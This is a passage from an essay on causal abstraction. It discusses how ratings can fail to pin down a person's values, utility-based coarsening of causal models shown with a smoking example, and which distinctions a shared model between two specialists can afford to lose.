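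Lang and Forré also show what happens when a person never perceives a feature. In their example, an evaluator rates pieces of code without noticing that one contains a security vulnerability. Since the evaluator sees no vulnerabilities in any of the code, the ratings are compatible with any weight on them, including a positive one. The epidemiologist's ratings would be equally uninformative about scars.

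The evaluator can remove the ambiguity by rating another piece of code with a vulnerability that they do notice. Prior knowledge about the possible weights can also remove it. In the story example, we can leave out the third story and the other three ratings are still enough if we know that Alice's weight for scariness is the negative of her weight for moral lessons. Linear translation recovers a distinction if the other model's features already contain it, but otherwise someone has to supply the distinction.

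### Coarsening by what matters to a decision

A third approach is to build the value into the coarsening from the beginning. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, criticise the method of Chalupka and colleagues for considering only probabilities. In their example, a person decides whether to smoke, and the model predicts the age at death. The last column gives the expected utilities that follow from the preferences they assume:

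| Choice | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772 |
| Another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729 |
| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947 |

The purely causal method keeps the two kinds of cigarette apart because their effects differ slightly. It merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or later because the two are equally likely whatever the person chooses.

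Kinney and Watson's method merges two effects only if they have the same utility under every choice, so it keeps early and late death separate. It sorts the choices into those with the highest expected utility and the rest. Here it merges the two kinds of cigarette, because not smoking has a higher expected utility than smoking either.

In data on Pacific winds and sea temperatures, the causal method found four wind patterns. For an agent with a strong preference for temperatures near 26 °C, the new method singled out only one, an extreme version of the westerly winds that cause El Niño.

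The simplification depends on which options are available. For someone who is certain to smoke, the two brands differ by 43 units of utility, but the coarse model omits this difference.

The method can also make it harder for two people to find a shared model. If the specialists could choose a patient's type, the surgeon would choose either type 1 or type 2, which gives the partition 12|3456. The epidemiologist, who wants to minimise contagion, would choose type 1, which gives 1|23456. These partitions cross-cut, and their finest common coarsening is a single block. The specialists would lose even the distinction between 1234 and 56, which their original models shared.

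Kinney and Watson consider the objection that their method merely repeats what the user already cares about, and reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a tool for one agent, but it means the distinction between early and late death comes from outside the causal model.

Other methods of this kind also need someone to specify what matters. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) simplifies a cause with respect to a chosen effect. Cao and Zhou (2024), in *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions*, keep the parts of a state that matter to the current decision. They point out that the causal graph alone isn't enough to identify these parts, because which parts matter also depends on how rewards vary with the state.

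### Distinctions worth losing

Some distinctions that a shared model erases may have been confusions. Anyone who agrees with Rachels that killing is in itself no worse than letting die can give up that distinction without regret. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with more coherent concepts. A conflict between two specialists' categories might show that one of them categorized things wrongly.

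Lang and Forré describe a person who watches a robot hand press a button on a small grid and doesn't care how the scene is oriented. Merging each scene with its rotations and reflections erases no distinction that matters to this person. But Lang and Forré had to assume that the person's values ignore orientation. When they allowed values that depend on it, the ratings were no longer enough to determine what the person wanted.

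The finest common coarsening depends only on which blocks overlap, not on how much the distinctions between them matter. If the surgeon had separated category 12 from category 34 by the colour of the patients' admission forms instead of their risk of scars, the overlap graph would be identical and the result would again be 1234|56. The surgeon would then lose only a clerical detail, whereas erasing the distinction in scar risk loses a quarter of the variance in expected utility.

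Checking whether a distinction has causal effects would reveal the problem with the admission forms, but not which distinctions are worth keeping. Moral philosophers agree on the causal facts behind Rachels's distinction but dispute its importance. Frances Kamm, for example, argues that if killing one of the two men could bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.
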